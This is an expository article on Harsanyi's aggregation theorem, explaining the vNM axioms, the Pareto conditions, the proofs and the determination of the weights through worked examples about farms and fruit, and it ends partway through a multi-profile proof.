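# Can a group be treated as a single utility-maximising individual? Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and its limits under risk

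## What would it mean for a group to have a utility function?

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher the more a person likes the outcome. Economists use these functions to model how one person chooses when the results depend partly on chance. They often model a household, a firm or a country the same way, as one decision-maker with one utility function, although it consists of many people with different tastes. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) proved the best-known result on the form a group's utility function can take, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Roughly, if a group and all its members choose consistently under risk, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

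It is already a lot to assume that a group chooses consistently, because its choices can be inconsistent even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three partners own a farm and must decide whether to plant wheat, barley or beans, all of which are risky because the harvest depends on the weather. The first partner ranks wheat above barley above beans. The second ranks barley above beans above wheat, and the third ranks beans above wheat above barley. They decide by majority vote, two crops at a time. Wheat beats barley by two votes to one, barley beats beans by two to one, and beans beat wheat by two to one. No utility function can describe the partnership's choices, because it would have to assign wheat a higher number than barley, barley a higher number than beans, and beans a higher number than wheat.

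Nicolas de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. It can cost the partners money. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, describes how a trader could exploit a single person with circular preferences, and a trader could exploit the partners in the same way. The partners hold wheat seed. The trader offers to swap it for beans for a small fee, and a majority accepts. The trader then swaps the beans for barley for a second fee, and the barley for wheat for a third. A majority approves each trade, but the partners end up with wheat again and have paid three fees.

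How often such cycles occur depends on how voters rank the options. If every combination of rankings is equally likely, cycles become more common as the number of voters or options grows, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Cycles cannot occur if the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each voter has a favourite point and likes other options less the further they are from it.

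Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem in general. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure for turning members' rankings into a group ranking meets five conditions at once. The procedure must accept any combination of rankings, and it must always return a complete ranking without cycles. It must rank one option above another whenever every member strictly prefers it. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on how the members rank those two, and it must not simply copy one member's ranking. Majority voting meets all of these conditions except that it can produce cycles.

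Harsanyi's theorem does not contradict Arrow's, because it answers a different question. Arrow looked for one procedure that would work for every possible set of members. Harsanyi took the members' preferences as fixed, assumed that the group also had an orderly ranking, and worked out what that ranking must look like. Another difference, which Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, is that Arrow's options have no internal structure, whereas Harsanyi's are lotteries.

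### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. Planting wheat is a lottery if the farmer knows the chances of each harvest, and a certain outcome is a lottery with probability one on a single result. The prizes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries, as when someone flips a coin to decide which of two gambles to take. Only the final probabilities count. In Stefánsson's example, £5,000 for three heads in a row is worth exactly as much as £5,000 for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, since both have a one in eight chance.

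In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, asked when a person's preferences over lotteries can be represented by a utility function. Their answer was a short list of conditions, the vNM axioms. The list varies slightly from author to author, but four axioms are standard.

Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is demanding because there are so many lotteries. Stefánsson quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who doubted that a rational person must have definite preferences among far-fetched gambles that will never come up. The doubt seems stronger for a committee, which would need settled preferences among gambles it has never discussed.

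Transitivity rules out the farm's problem. If someone likes wheat at least as much as barley, and barley at least as much as beans, they must like wheat at least as much as beans. The same holds for any three lotteries.

Continuity requires that, for any good, middling and bad lottery, there is some probability at which a gamble between the good one and the bad one is exactly as attractive as the middling one. A common objection is that nobody would accept any chance of death for the sake of £10. Stefánsson replies that people would cross a road to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, and crossing a road carries a very small chance of death.

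Independence is the axiom behind most of the later disputes about groups. Under this axiom, if a person prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the preference. Suppose a farmer prefers planting barley to planting wheat, then learns that there is a one-in-three chance of hail that would destroy either crop. The farmer should still plant barley, because the outcome if it hails is the same for both crops.

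By the representation theorem, a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) gives a short proof for a finite number of outcomes. By Continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its utility is defined as the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence permits replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain, and the total chance of the best one is the original lottery's expected utility. Between two such gambles, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of the best outcome.

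So there is no separate assumption that people ought to care about averages. The averaging comes from substituting equivalent gambles and multiplying probabilities.

### The zero and the unit are arbitrary

In Stefánsson's example, someone likes apples best, then bananas, then citrus fruit, and is indifferent between a banana for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of an apple and a 25% chance of a citrus fruit. If the apple has utility 1 and the citrus fruit has utility 0, the banana has utility 0.75.

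The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Multiplying every number by 20 and adding 10 gives the citrus fruit 10, the banana 25 and the apple 30. The gamble now has an expected utility of 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25, the same as the banana, so the new numbers describe the same preferences. The banana is still three quarters of the way up from citrus fruit to apple. Squaring the original numbers also keeps the three fruits in the right order, but it lowers the banana to about 0.56 while the gamble's expected utility stays at 0.75. This would wrongly imply that the person prefers the gamble to the banana.

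In general, one may multiply a vNM utility function by any positive number and add any constant, and no other change preserves the rule that a lottery's utility is the expected utility of its outcomes. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and in the size of a degree. Mongin and Pivato warn against reading too much into this, because the uniqueness holds only among functions that keep the expected-utility form. Cubing every lottery's expected utility would still rank all lotteries correctly, although the cubed figures would no longer be expected utilities.

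Because the scale of each person's utilities is a free choice, a sum of utilities across a group has no definite meaning until someone has chosen the scales or the weights. Suppose a second person, also on a scale from 0 to 1, gives bananas 0.6. It does not follow that the first person enjoys bananas more, because the preferences of two separate people do not fix a common unit. Moving the second person to a scale from 0 to 100 would change nothing about that person, but an unweighted sum of the two utilities would then match the second person's preferences in almost every case.

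### Whose preference is the group's?

A group can have a utility function without having a mind. Hänni stresses that the representation theorem is purely about behaviour, so a person whose choices satisfy the axioms need not calculate expected utilities, or even have the concept. In the same way, a group has a vNM utility function if the ranking of lotteries attributed to it satisfies the axioms. The ranking may belong to a parliament, a trustee or an outsider judging what would be best for everyone. Mongin and Pivato use the term "social observer" for whoever makes the comparison, whether a person or an institution. Hänni's examples include the European Union deciding for its member states, a family deciding for its members, a person deciding for their own future selves, and an AI agent acting for a number of humans. Hänni adds that some groups may reasonably have preferences that they do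 not hold on behalf of their members, in which case the members' utilities could not fully account for the group's preferences.

One small example is enough for most of what follows. A group has two members, and its decisions can lead to four outcomes.

| Outcome | Who gains | First member's utility | Second member's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | 1 | 1 |
| B | only the first | 1 | 0 |
| C | only the second | 0 | 1 |
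| D | neither | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, a member's expected utility is the chance that this member gains. For the first member that is the probability of A plus the probability of B, and for the second it is the probability of A plus the probability of C. Using 0 and 1 for both members sets a scale and does not imply that a gain matters equally to each.

One lottery gives an even chance of A or D, so either both members gain or neither does. Another gives an even chance of B or C, so exactly one of them gains. Each member has a 50% chance of gaining in either lottery and is therefore indifferent between them. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) bases its explanation of the theorem on a pair of this kind, in which two people's fortunes are correlated in one lottery and anti-correlated in the other.

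### The Pareto conditions

The conditions that link a group's ranking to its members' rankings are named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. They all apply only where the members do not disagree.

Under Pareto indifference, if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. In the example, the group must be indifferent between the even chance of A or D and the even chance of B or C. This condition alone does not make the group benevolent. Hänni notes that a group whose utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities also satisfies it. Such a group would rank D, where nobody gains, above A.

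Strong Pareto adds to Pareto indifference the requirement that the group prefer one lottery to another if at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference. The group must then rank A above B, because the first member gains either way and the second gains only in A. A group that copied the first member's preferences would violate Strong Pareto here, because it would be indifferent between A and B.

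Weak Pareto applies only when every member strictly prefers one lottery to another, and it then requires the group to prefer that lottery too. If two members have exactly opposite preferences, they never strictly prefer the same lottery, so Weak Pareto allows any group ranking.

### Before and after the outcome is known

The members agree about the two even-chance lotteries only as long as nobody knows the result. Economists call a judgement made before the outcome is known *ex ante*, and one made afterwards *ex post*. Both lotteries give each member the same chance of a gain ex ante. But the lottery over A and D always leaves the members equally well off ex post, while the lottery over B and C always leaves one with a gain and the other without. An ex post Pareto condition compares only final outcomes, so it can rank A above D but doesn't apply to a comparison of the two lotteries. An ex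 ante Pareto condition settles that comparison. The conditions defined above, like Harsanyi's, are ex ante.

Everything so far also assumes that the members agree on the probabilities. Economists call this case "risk", and call it "uncertainty" when the probabilities are not given. Stefánsson's examples are a European roulette wheel, where each number has a 1 in 37 chance, and a bet on a football match, where nobody knows how likely the star striker is to get injured. Risk also covers probabilities estimated from enough data. If an operation has succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients, the next patient can reasonably treat 99% as the known probability. Under uncertainty, each person has to rely on subjective probabilities, which may differ between members, and this makes unanimity less trustworthy. For example, two men may both want a duel because each overrates his chance of winning.

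### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether a group "has a utility function" may mean any of three things. One is whether the group ranks lotteries consistently, meaning that its ranking satisfies the vNM axioms. The farm partners' ranking under majority rule does not satisfy them.

Another question is whether the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, possibly with a constant added. Harsanyi's theorem addresses this question, and a group can be consistent without having such a utility function. In the four-outcome example, a group that cares only about complete success assigns utility 1 to A and 0 to B, C and D. It maximises expected utility, so its ranking is consistent. But no choice of weights and constant reproduces those numbers. The constant must be zero because D has utility 0, the first member's weight must be zero because B has utility 0, and the second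 member's must be zero because C does. The sum then gives A a utility of 0 instead of 1. The group also prefers an even chance of A or D to an even chance of B or C, although both its members are indifferent.

Even if a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, its ranking may lack properties that the members' rankings share. When money is at stake, such properties include how much risk someone will accept and how strongly future risk makes them save. If the two members have equal weights, A has a group utility of 2, B and C have 1, and D has 0. Each member's utility takes only two values, but the group's takes three. The group is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or D, whereas the first member prefers B and the second prefers the gamble. By contrast, the utility of the group that cares only about complete success takes two values, as its members'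 utilities do, but is not a weighted sum of theirs.

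## Why does shared indifference force the group's utility to be a weighted sum?

The group that cares only about complete success prefers one of the two even-chance lotteries, although both its members are indifferent between them. By Harsanyi's theorem, if a group maximises expected utility but its utility is not a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant, its members will all be indifferent between some pair of lotteries when the group is not.

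The usual statement runs the other way. Suppose that every member of a group has vNM preferences over the same lotteries, that the group has vNM preferences over them too, and that the group satisfies Pareto indifference. Pick any vNM utility function for each of the m members, u₁ to uₘ, and any vNM utility function U for the group. Then there are numbers c₀, c₁, …, cₘ such that, for every outcome,

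U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₘuₘ.

Here c₀ is the constant and the other numbers are the members' weights. The same equation holds for lotteries, with expected utilities in place of utilities, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Pivato points out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* that the weights need not be positive in this version.

The converse also holds. If U has this form and two lotteries give each member the same expected utility, they also give the group the same expected utility. So when everyone has vNM preferences, Pareto indifference and the weighted sum are equivalent. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) state the result this way in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*.

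### What Harsanyi wanted the theorem for

Harsanyi was trying to give utilitarianism a foundation. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill judged a state of society by the sum of everyone's well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that Mill and later utilitarians argued for other parts of the doctrine but took the summing for granted.

From the 1930s, many economists doubted that such a sum meant anything, because they thought a utility function recorded only the order in which someone ranks things. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008), in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, illustrate the difficulty with two people. Antoinette prefers x to y and gives them utilities of 2 and 0. Bernard prefers y to x and gives x a utility of 1 and y a utility of 2. The sum favours x, by 3 to 2. But giving y a utility of 5 would represent Bernard's ranking equally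 well, and then the sum favours y, by 5 to 3, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities contain more information because they also reflect how people rank gambles. Even so, most commentators in the following decade thought these utilities had little or no relevance to judgements about society's welfare. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe Harsanyi's work as an attempt to refute that view.

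Harsanyi's 1955 argument starts with a ranking that somebody already holds of what would be better or worse for society as a whole, not with a sum of utilities. Harsanyi called this ranking the person's moral or social preferences, as distinct from their personal ones. Because the ranking comes first, doubling all of Bernard's utilities leaves it unchanged and halves his weight in the sum. Pareto indifference also mattered morally to Harsanyi because it made social judgements depend on individuals alone, without appeal to "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". The theorem leaves open whether a weighted sum of vNM utilities is a sum of well-being.

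Harsanyi had already published a different argument in 1953, the impartial observer theorem. An observer imagines having an equal chance of being any member of society, with that member's circumstances and preferences. Suppose the observer maximises expected utility in this lottery and, when certain to be a particular member, ranks options as that member does. Then the observer ranks options by the average of the members' utilities. The equal weights come from the equal chances, and the argument uses no Pareto condition. It requires an observer who can compare life as one person with life as another, each with that person's own tastes. Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can do this fully, since Alice may be able to take on some of the relevant features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all. Harsanyi thought the aggregation theorem revealed less about the nature of morality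 than the observer argument did, but rested on much weaker assumptions.

### The four-outcome case

Both members are indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, so under Pareto indifference the group is too. Since the group ranks lotteries by expected utility, this means that

½U(A) + ½U(D) = ½U(B) + ½U(C).

Doubling both sides gives U(A) + U(D) = U(B) + U(C). The zero of a vNM utility function is arbitrary, so we can set U(D) = 0, which gives U(A) = U(B) + U(C). The group's utility when both members gain is therefore the sum of its utilities when each gains alone. The first member's weight is U(B) and the second's is U(C).

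Suppose the group gives B a utility of 3 and C a utility of 2. Then it must give A exactly 5. If it gave A 6, because it valued the members succeeding together, the coin flip over A and D would have an expected utility of 3, and the group would prefer it to the flip over B and C, which has an expected utility of 2.5. If it gave A 4, the flip over A and D would have an expected utility of 2, and the group would prefer the flip over B and C. Either way, the group would have a preference that neither member has.

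Pareto indifference rules out a group's concern for togetherness only when its members lack that concern. Suppose the first member dislikes gaining alone, and so gives B a utility of 0.8 and A a utility of 1. The flip over B and C is now worth 0.4 to this member, and the flip over A and D is worth 0.5. The members are no longer both indifferent between the two flips, so Pareto indifference does not apply, and the group may prefer the flip over A and D.

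### The proof for any finite number of outcomes

The general proof depends on finding a pair of lotteries that plays the same role as the two coin flips. Hänni gives a short version, inspired by the economist Peter Hammond's 1992 proof.

We can write each utility function as a vector, a list with one number for each outcome. With the outcomes in the order A, B, C, D, the first member's vector is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the second's is (1, 0, 1, 0). A lottery is also a vector, whose entries are probabilities, so an even chance of A or D is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). The expected utility of a lottery is the inner product of the utility vector and the lottery vector, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Two vectors are perpendicular if their inner product is zero.

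Let the constant vector have a 1 in every place. The span of this vector and the members' vectors is the set of all vectors we can get by multiplying each one by a number and adding the results. The theorem amounts to the claim that the group's vector lies in this span, since c₀ times the constant vector, plus c₁ times the first member's vector, and so on, is a weighted sum of the members' vectors plus a constant.

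Any vector splits into a part in the span and a remainder perpendicular to everything in the span, much as a leaning pole splits into its height and the shadow it casts on the floor when the sun is directly overhead. Let w be the remainder of the group's vector. If w is zero, the group's vector lies in the span and there is nothing left to prove, so suppose w is not zero.

We can treat w as a change in probabilities. We start with the lottery that gives each of the n outcomes probability 1/n and add εw, where ε is a small positive number. This raises the probabilities of some outcomes and lowers those of others. The probabilities still add up to one, because w is perpendicular to the constant vector and so its entries add up to zero. If ε is small enough, none of the new probabilities is negative, because every outcome started with a positive probability. The result is therefore a lottery.

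Since w is perpendicular to each member's vector, adding εw doesn't change any member's expected utility. Every member is therefore indifferent between the old lottery and the new one, so by Pareto indifference the group must be indifferent too.

But the group's expected utility has changed by ε times the inner product of U and w. The part of U that lies in the span contributes nothing, because it is perpendicular to w. The remainder contributes the inner product of w with itself, which is the sum of the squares of its entries and is positive if w is not zero. The group would then strictly prefer the new lottery, which contradicts Pareto indifference. Hence w must be zero, and the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant.

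For the group that cares only about complete success, w is not zero. The group's vector is (1, 0, 0, 0). The part in the span is (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), which is half the sum of the members' vectors, minus 0.25 in every entry. The remainder w is (0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25). Adding w to the lottery that gives each outcome a 25% chance produces (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), the even chance of A or D. Subtracting w produces the even chance of B or C. Each member has a 50% chance of gaining in each of the three lotteries, but the group's chance of complete success is 25% in the original lottery, 50% after adding w and zero after subtracting it.

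The geometry also shows when the theorem rules out little. Vectors for four outcomes have four dimensions, and in the example the span has three, so only one direction is perpendicular to it and the example produced a single equation. If B, C and D were the only possible outcomes, the span would include every vector, and no change in the probabilities would leave both members indifferent. Any group utility function would then be a weighted sum plus a constant, even one that ranked D highest and gave each member a weight of −1. So Pareto indifference alone may not restrict a large group whose members have very different tastes and only a few outcomes to choose from.

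### What each premise contributes

The proof uses Pareto indifference only once, for a single pair of lotteries. Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity help ensure that the utilities in the vectors exist. Most of the remaining steps rely on Independence, which the theorem assumes for both the members and the group.

Independence makes a member's indifference lines straight. If every lottery over three outcomes is drawn as a point in a triangle, the lotteries that an expected-utility maximiser finds equally good lie on parallel straight lines. Suppose a trustee who satisfies Independence acts for one person who violates it and has curved indifference lines. Pareto indifference requires the trustee to be indifferent between all the points on any one of the person's curves. Straight parallel lines cannot follow a curve, so the trustee can comply only by being indifferent between all lotteries.

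A group whose preferences violate Independence can satisfy Pareto indifference without its utility being a weighted sum. Suppose a group ranks lotteries by multiplying the first member's chance of gaining by the second's. It satisfies Pareto indifference because its ranking depends only on those two chances. Its score is 1 for A and 0 for B, C and D, just as for the group that cares only about complete success. But an even chance of B or C scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the group prefers tossing a coin between B and C to having either one, even though it is indifferent between them. Independence forbids this. If B and C are equally good, then mixing each of them half and half with C must give equally good lotteries, and C mixed with C is simply C. The group that cares only about complete success, by contrast, satisfies Independence but violates Pareto indifference.

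d’Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, describe the effect of the group's Independence in another way. They consider rankings of lists of utilities, with one number for each member. For such a ranking, they prove, Independence is equivalent to the following condition: the ranking never changes when one adds a constant to each member's utility, possibly a different constant for each member, and multiplies everyone's utility by the same positive number. In other words, the ranking depends on how much each member gains or loses and takes no account of the level from which they start.

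The multiplying rule fails this test. It ranks utilities of (0.5, 0.5) above (1, 0), because the products are 0.25 and 0. Adding 10 to the second member's utility in both lists reverses the ranking, with (1, 10) now above (0.5, 10.5), because the products are 10 and 5.25. Under a weighted sum, the extra 10 adds the same amount to both totals, so the ranking stays the same.

Under Pareto indifference, the group's expected utility can depend only on the members' expected utilities. If two lotteries are mixed half and half, each member's expected utility for the mixture is midway between that member's expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the same is true of the group. Mixtures in other proportions give the corresponding weighted averages. The function that takes the members' expected utilities to the group's therefore has a graph with no bends, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

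### Is the result a trick?

A blog post called *Harsanyi's trick* uses an argument of this kind to attack the theorem. Its example is a travel agency whose customers care only about how far they travel (remoteness) and how long they stay (duration), each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Customers like the longest trip at zero distance exactly as much as the farthest trip of zero length, and prefer both to no holiday. The agency also sells lotteries over holidays, and the post defines a lottery's remoteness and duration as the averages for its possible trips. If the customers' utilities follow the expectation rule and depend only on remoteness and duration, even for lotteries, then the value of every holiday must be its remoteness plus its duration.

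That conclusion is absurd, because one could measure remoteness in kilometres or by the logarithm of kilometres, and the value of a holiday cannot be a straight-line function of both. According to the post, the trick lies in how the assumptions interact. The claim that only remoteness and duration matter seems harmless until the remoteness of a lottery is defined as its average remoteness. It then implies that a coin flip between staying at home and going as far as possible is exactly as good as a certain trip of half the distance. The post concludes that Harsanyi's theorem does not provide a plausible route to adding up people's good. A reader commented that one could call any proof a trick on these grounds.

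The post is right about where the argument gets its strength, but its comparison with holidays is not quite fair to Harsanyi. The travel example stipulates the averaging, and nothing in the customers' preferences supports it. In Harsanyi's theorem, a member's vNM utility for a lottery is an average because the member's own preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms. If the member dislikes gambling on distance, the utilities already reflect this, so there is no need to choose between kilometres and their logarithm. The objection is much stronger against anyone who sums some other measure, such as income or happiness, without first showing that a lottery is worth its average on that measure.

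### A derivation with fruit

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk aim to make the theorem intuitive with as little mathematics as possible. Their derivation also shows how the members' intermediate utilities enter the group's scale. The four-outcome example cannot show this because each member in it has only two levels of utility.

Ann and Bob each receive one piece of fruit, and both like bananas best and coconuts least. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. We want to find the group's utility if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

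Suppose an apple is as good for Ann as an even chance of a banana or a coconut, so its utility for her is 0.5. Suppose a strawberry is as good for Bob as an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut, so its utility for him is 0.8. The group must also decide how much each person's banana matters. Suppose it assigns a utility of 0.6 to Ann getting a banana and Bob a coconut, and 0.4 to the reverse.

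In the first outcome, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. Ann is indifferent between her apple and an even chance of a banana or a coconut. Bob gets a coconut either way, so he is indifferent too. The group must therefore also be indifferent, so the outcome is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

The last step is to compare two coin flips. In the first, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the second, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both flips give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so each of them is indifferent between the flips and the group must be too. The second flip is worth the average of 0.3 and 0.32, which is 0.31, so the first must also be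 worth 0.31. Since both getting coconuts is worth 0, Ann getting an apple and Bob a strawberry must be worth twice that, or 0.62. This is Ann's 0.5 times her weight of 0.6, plus Bob's 0.8 times his weight of 0.4.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the group's utility takes the form of a sum mainly because of the rules for multiplying and adding probabilities, which enter through expected utility theory. The Pareto principle connects cases where people receive things together with cases where each has the same chance of receiving them separately.

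### The gap in Harsanyi's own proof

The fruit derivation depends on being able to give Ann any fruit while Bob gets a coconut, and the other way round. Harsanyi's original proof relied on a similar assumption without stating it.

According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi used essentially the same proof in 1955 and in a 1977 book. The proof includes a lemma that if one lottery has some multiple of another's utility, say half, on every member's scale, it has the same multiple on the group's scale. The lemma follows from the premises once all the scales share a zero. In the four-outcome example, an even chance of A or D is worth half as much as A to both members and to the group. By Pareto indifference, any other lottery worth half as much as A to both members is equally good for the group. The problem is an assumption elsewhere in the proof, roughly that one can freely recombine different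 people's outcomes.

Fleurbaey and colleagues call the missing assumption Independent Prospects. It requires that, for each member, there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone except that member is indifferent. Two members with identical preferences violate it, because whenever one is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the other. The four-outcome group also violates it, less obviously, if a third member joins whose utilities for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the sums of the first two members' utilities. Whenever any two of these three people are indifferent between two lotteries, the third must be too, so an argument that relies on changing each member's expected utility separately does not apply.

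Gustafsson and Kowalczyk see no objection to the assumption in ethics, because an ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible. That defence is weaker for a family or a firm with preferences over its actual options, since its members often gain or lose together.

The theorem is true without the assumption. In the proof with vectors, the third member's vector already lies in the span of the other two, so adding it leaves the remainder w unchanged, and the proof works without any recombining. However, more than one set of weights may then describe the same group. Weights of 1, 1 and 0 for these three members give the same group utility as weights of 0, 0 and 1.

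Proofs that do not need Harsanyi's unstated assumption seem to have appeared before anyone pointed the assumption out. D'Aspremont and Mongin credit such proofs to Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981, while Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit the philosopher Michael Resnik with first pointing out the assumption, in 1983. Peter Fishburn, who cited Resnik's paper, published another proof in 1984, and Border returned to the subject in 1985. These later proofs used linear algebra instead of Harsanyi's recombination of outcomes. Harsanyi stated the assumption openly only in 1992, the year Hammond published his simpler proof.

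Others made the result more general. Danan and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Bernard De Meyer and Philippe Mongin for a rigorous proof in a general setting, and Mongin and Pivato cite a 1997 proof by Lin Zhou that covers infinitely many individuals. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, list thirteen papers from 1979 to 2005 that extend or vary the theorem. They also note that Harsanyi did not identify the weights, and they add further axioms to determine them.

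## What fixes the weights, and how far can the premises be relaxed?

Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that weights exist but places almost no limits on their values. Under Pareto indifference alone, some may be zero or negative. Suppose the group in the four-outcome example gives the first member a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1. Its utility is then 0 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C and 0 for D. This utility satisfies Pareto indifference, as every weighted sum does, but it ranks B, where only the first member gains, above A, where both do.

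### Stronger Pareto conditions and the signs of the weights

We can rule out the grudge by requiring the group to like one lottery at least as much as another whenever every member does. In the example, both members like A at least as much as B, so the group must too, and the second member's weight cannot be negative. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, prove that under this condition some set of non-negative weights always describes the group. Under Strong Pareto, some set of positive weights does. The group in the example must then strictly prefer A to B, which is impossible if the second member's weight is zero.

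More than one set of weights may describe the same group. The third member in the previous section has a utility equal to the sum of the first two members' utilities. If the group's utility is also that sum, the group satisfies Strong Pareto, and weights of ½, ½ and ½ describe it, but so do weights of −1, −1 and 2. A positive weight also doesn't always give a member influence. If two members have exactly opposite preferences, with utilities u and −u, then weights of 2 and 1 produce a group with the first member's preferences, just as weights of 1 and 0 do.

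Weak Pareto is enough to produce a weighted sum, even though it does not mention indifference, provided that all the members strictly agree about at least one pair of lotteries. In the example, everyone prefers A to D. The group that cares only about complete success prefers an even chance of A or D to an even chance of B or C, although both members are indifferent. Suppose we give the B-or-C lottery a 1% chance of being replaced by A, and the A-or-D lottery a 1% chance of being replaced by D. Each member now has a 50.5% chance of gaining from the first lottery and a 49.5% chance from the second, so both strictly prefer the first. But the chance of complete success is 1% in the first and 49.5% in the second, so the group still prefers the second and violates Weak Pareto.

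The same method turns any violation of Pareto indifference into a violation of Weak Pareto, as long as everyone agrees in preferring one option to another. The group then maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with non-negative weights that are not all zero. Some weights may still have to be zero, because a group that adopts one member's preferences satisfies Weak Pareto.

John Weymark derived these consequences of Weak Pareto in 1993 for lotteries over a finite number of outcomes. De Meyer and Mongin reach the same results without that restriction and show why the agreement is necessary. If two members have opposite preferences, a group can satisfy Weak Pareto while caring only about something to which both are indifferent, so its utility is not a weighted sum of theirs. In another example, one member is indifferent between all options and the group reverses the other member's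 preferences. This group satisfies Weak Pareto, because the indifferent member never strictly prefers anything, and it also satisfies Pareto indifference, but the other member's weight has to be negative.

### When are the weights unique?

For given utility functions, the weights are unique if no member's utility is an affine combination of the others'. Then, for each member, there is a pair of lotteries whose difference matters only to that member (the Independent Prospects condition from the previous section), and the weights can be worked out from the group's choices. In the four-outcome example, B differs from D only for the first member, and C differs from D only for the second. If the group is indifferent between C for certain and a two-thirds chance of B with D otherwise, the second member's weight is two thirds of the first's. Only such ratios matter, because multiplying all the weights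 by the same positive number leaves the group's ranking unchanged.

The weights can be unique even when the theorem rules out no group utility function. With only the outcomes B, C and D, for example, the two members' utilities are independent, so the weights are unique, but Pareto indifference excludes nothing, as we saw. In general, a utility function on k outcomes is a list of k numbers, and weighted sums of k − 1 independent members' utilities, plus a constant, can produce every such list. So for a hundred people with independent utilities, Pareto indifference excludes some group utility functions only if there are at least 102 outcomes.

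Even when there are few outcomes, the stronger conditions exclude some group rankings. With B, C and D, Strong Pareto requires the group to rank both B and C above D. But it allows any ratio between the two members' weights, so the group may give one member a million times as much weight as the other.

### From one set of preferences to many

Harsanyi's theorem takes one set of members' preferences and one group ranking as given. Suppose a farming cooperative measures each member's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds the results, but gives double weight to anyone who prefers wheat to barley. For any fixed set of members' preferences, the cooperative has vNM preferences and satisfies Strong Pareto, and its utility is a weighted sum with positive weights. But a member who stops preferring wheat loses half their weight. The theorem allows this because its premises don't restrict how the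 group ranking changes when members' preferences change.

Coulhon and Mongin's *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (1989) points out that this undermines the claim in Harsanyi's 1977 book that the utilitarian rule of maximising average utility follows from the theorem. That rule gives everyone the same weight, whoever they are and whatever they want. This requirement, called anonymity, concerns what the group would do if two members exchanged utility functions, so stating it involves a second set of utilities for the same members. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection in 1986, asking for weights that did not depend on the utility functions being added.

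Coulhon and Mongin answered the objection by studying a rule that covers every possible list of members' vNM utility functions. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem: multi-profile version and unsettled questions*, gives a version closer to Arrow's framework. For each list, the rule must produce a group ranking that satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. It must also rank any two lotteries solely by the members' utilities for those two. If there are at least three outcomes, the same weights then apply to every list, and they are unique up to a common multiple. Strong Pareto makes the weights positive, and anonymity makes them equal.

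The central step of the proof shows that the group's ranking of two lotteries depends only on the members' utilities for them, whichever lotteries they are. Suppose the members have the same utilities for lotteries x and y on one list as for x′ and y on a second. Mongin constructs a third list on which x and x′ both have the utilities that x had on the first, and y keeps its own. The group ranks x against y the same way on the first and third lists, because the members' utilities for those two lotteries are the same on both. On the third list everyone is indifferent between x and x′, so the group must be too, and it ranks x′ against y as it ranks x against y. The members' utilities for x′ and y are the same on the third and second lists, so this ranking also holds on the second. The group is therefore ranking lists of numbers, one for each member. This ranking also satisfies the vNM axioms,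 so a weighted sum represents it.

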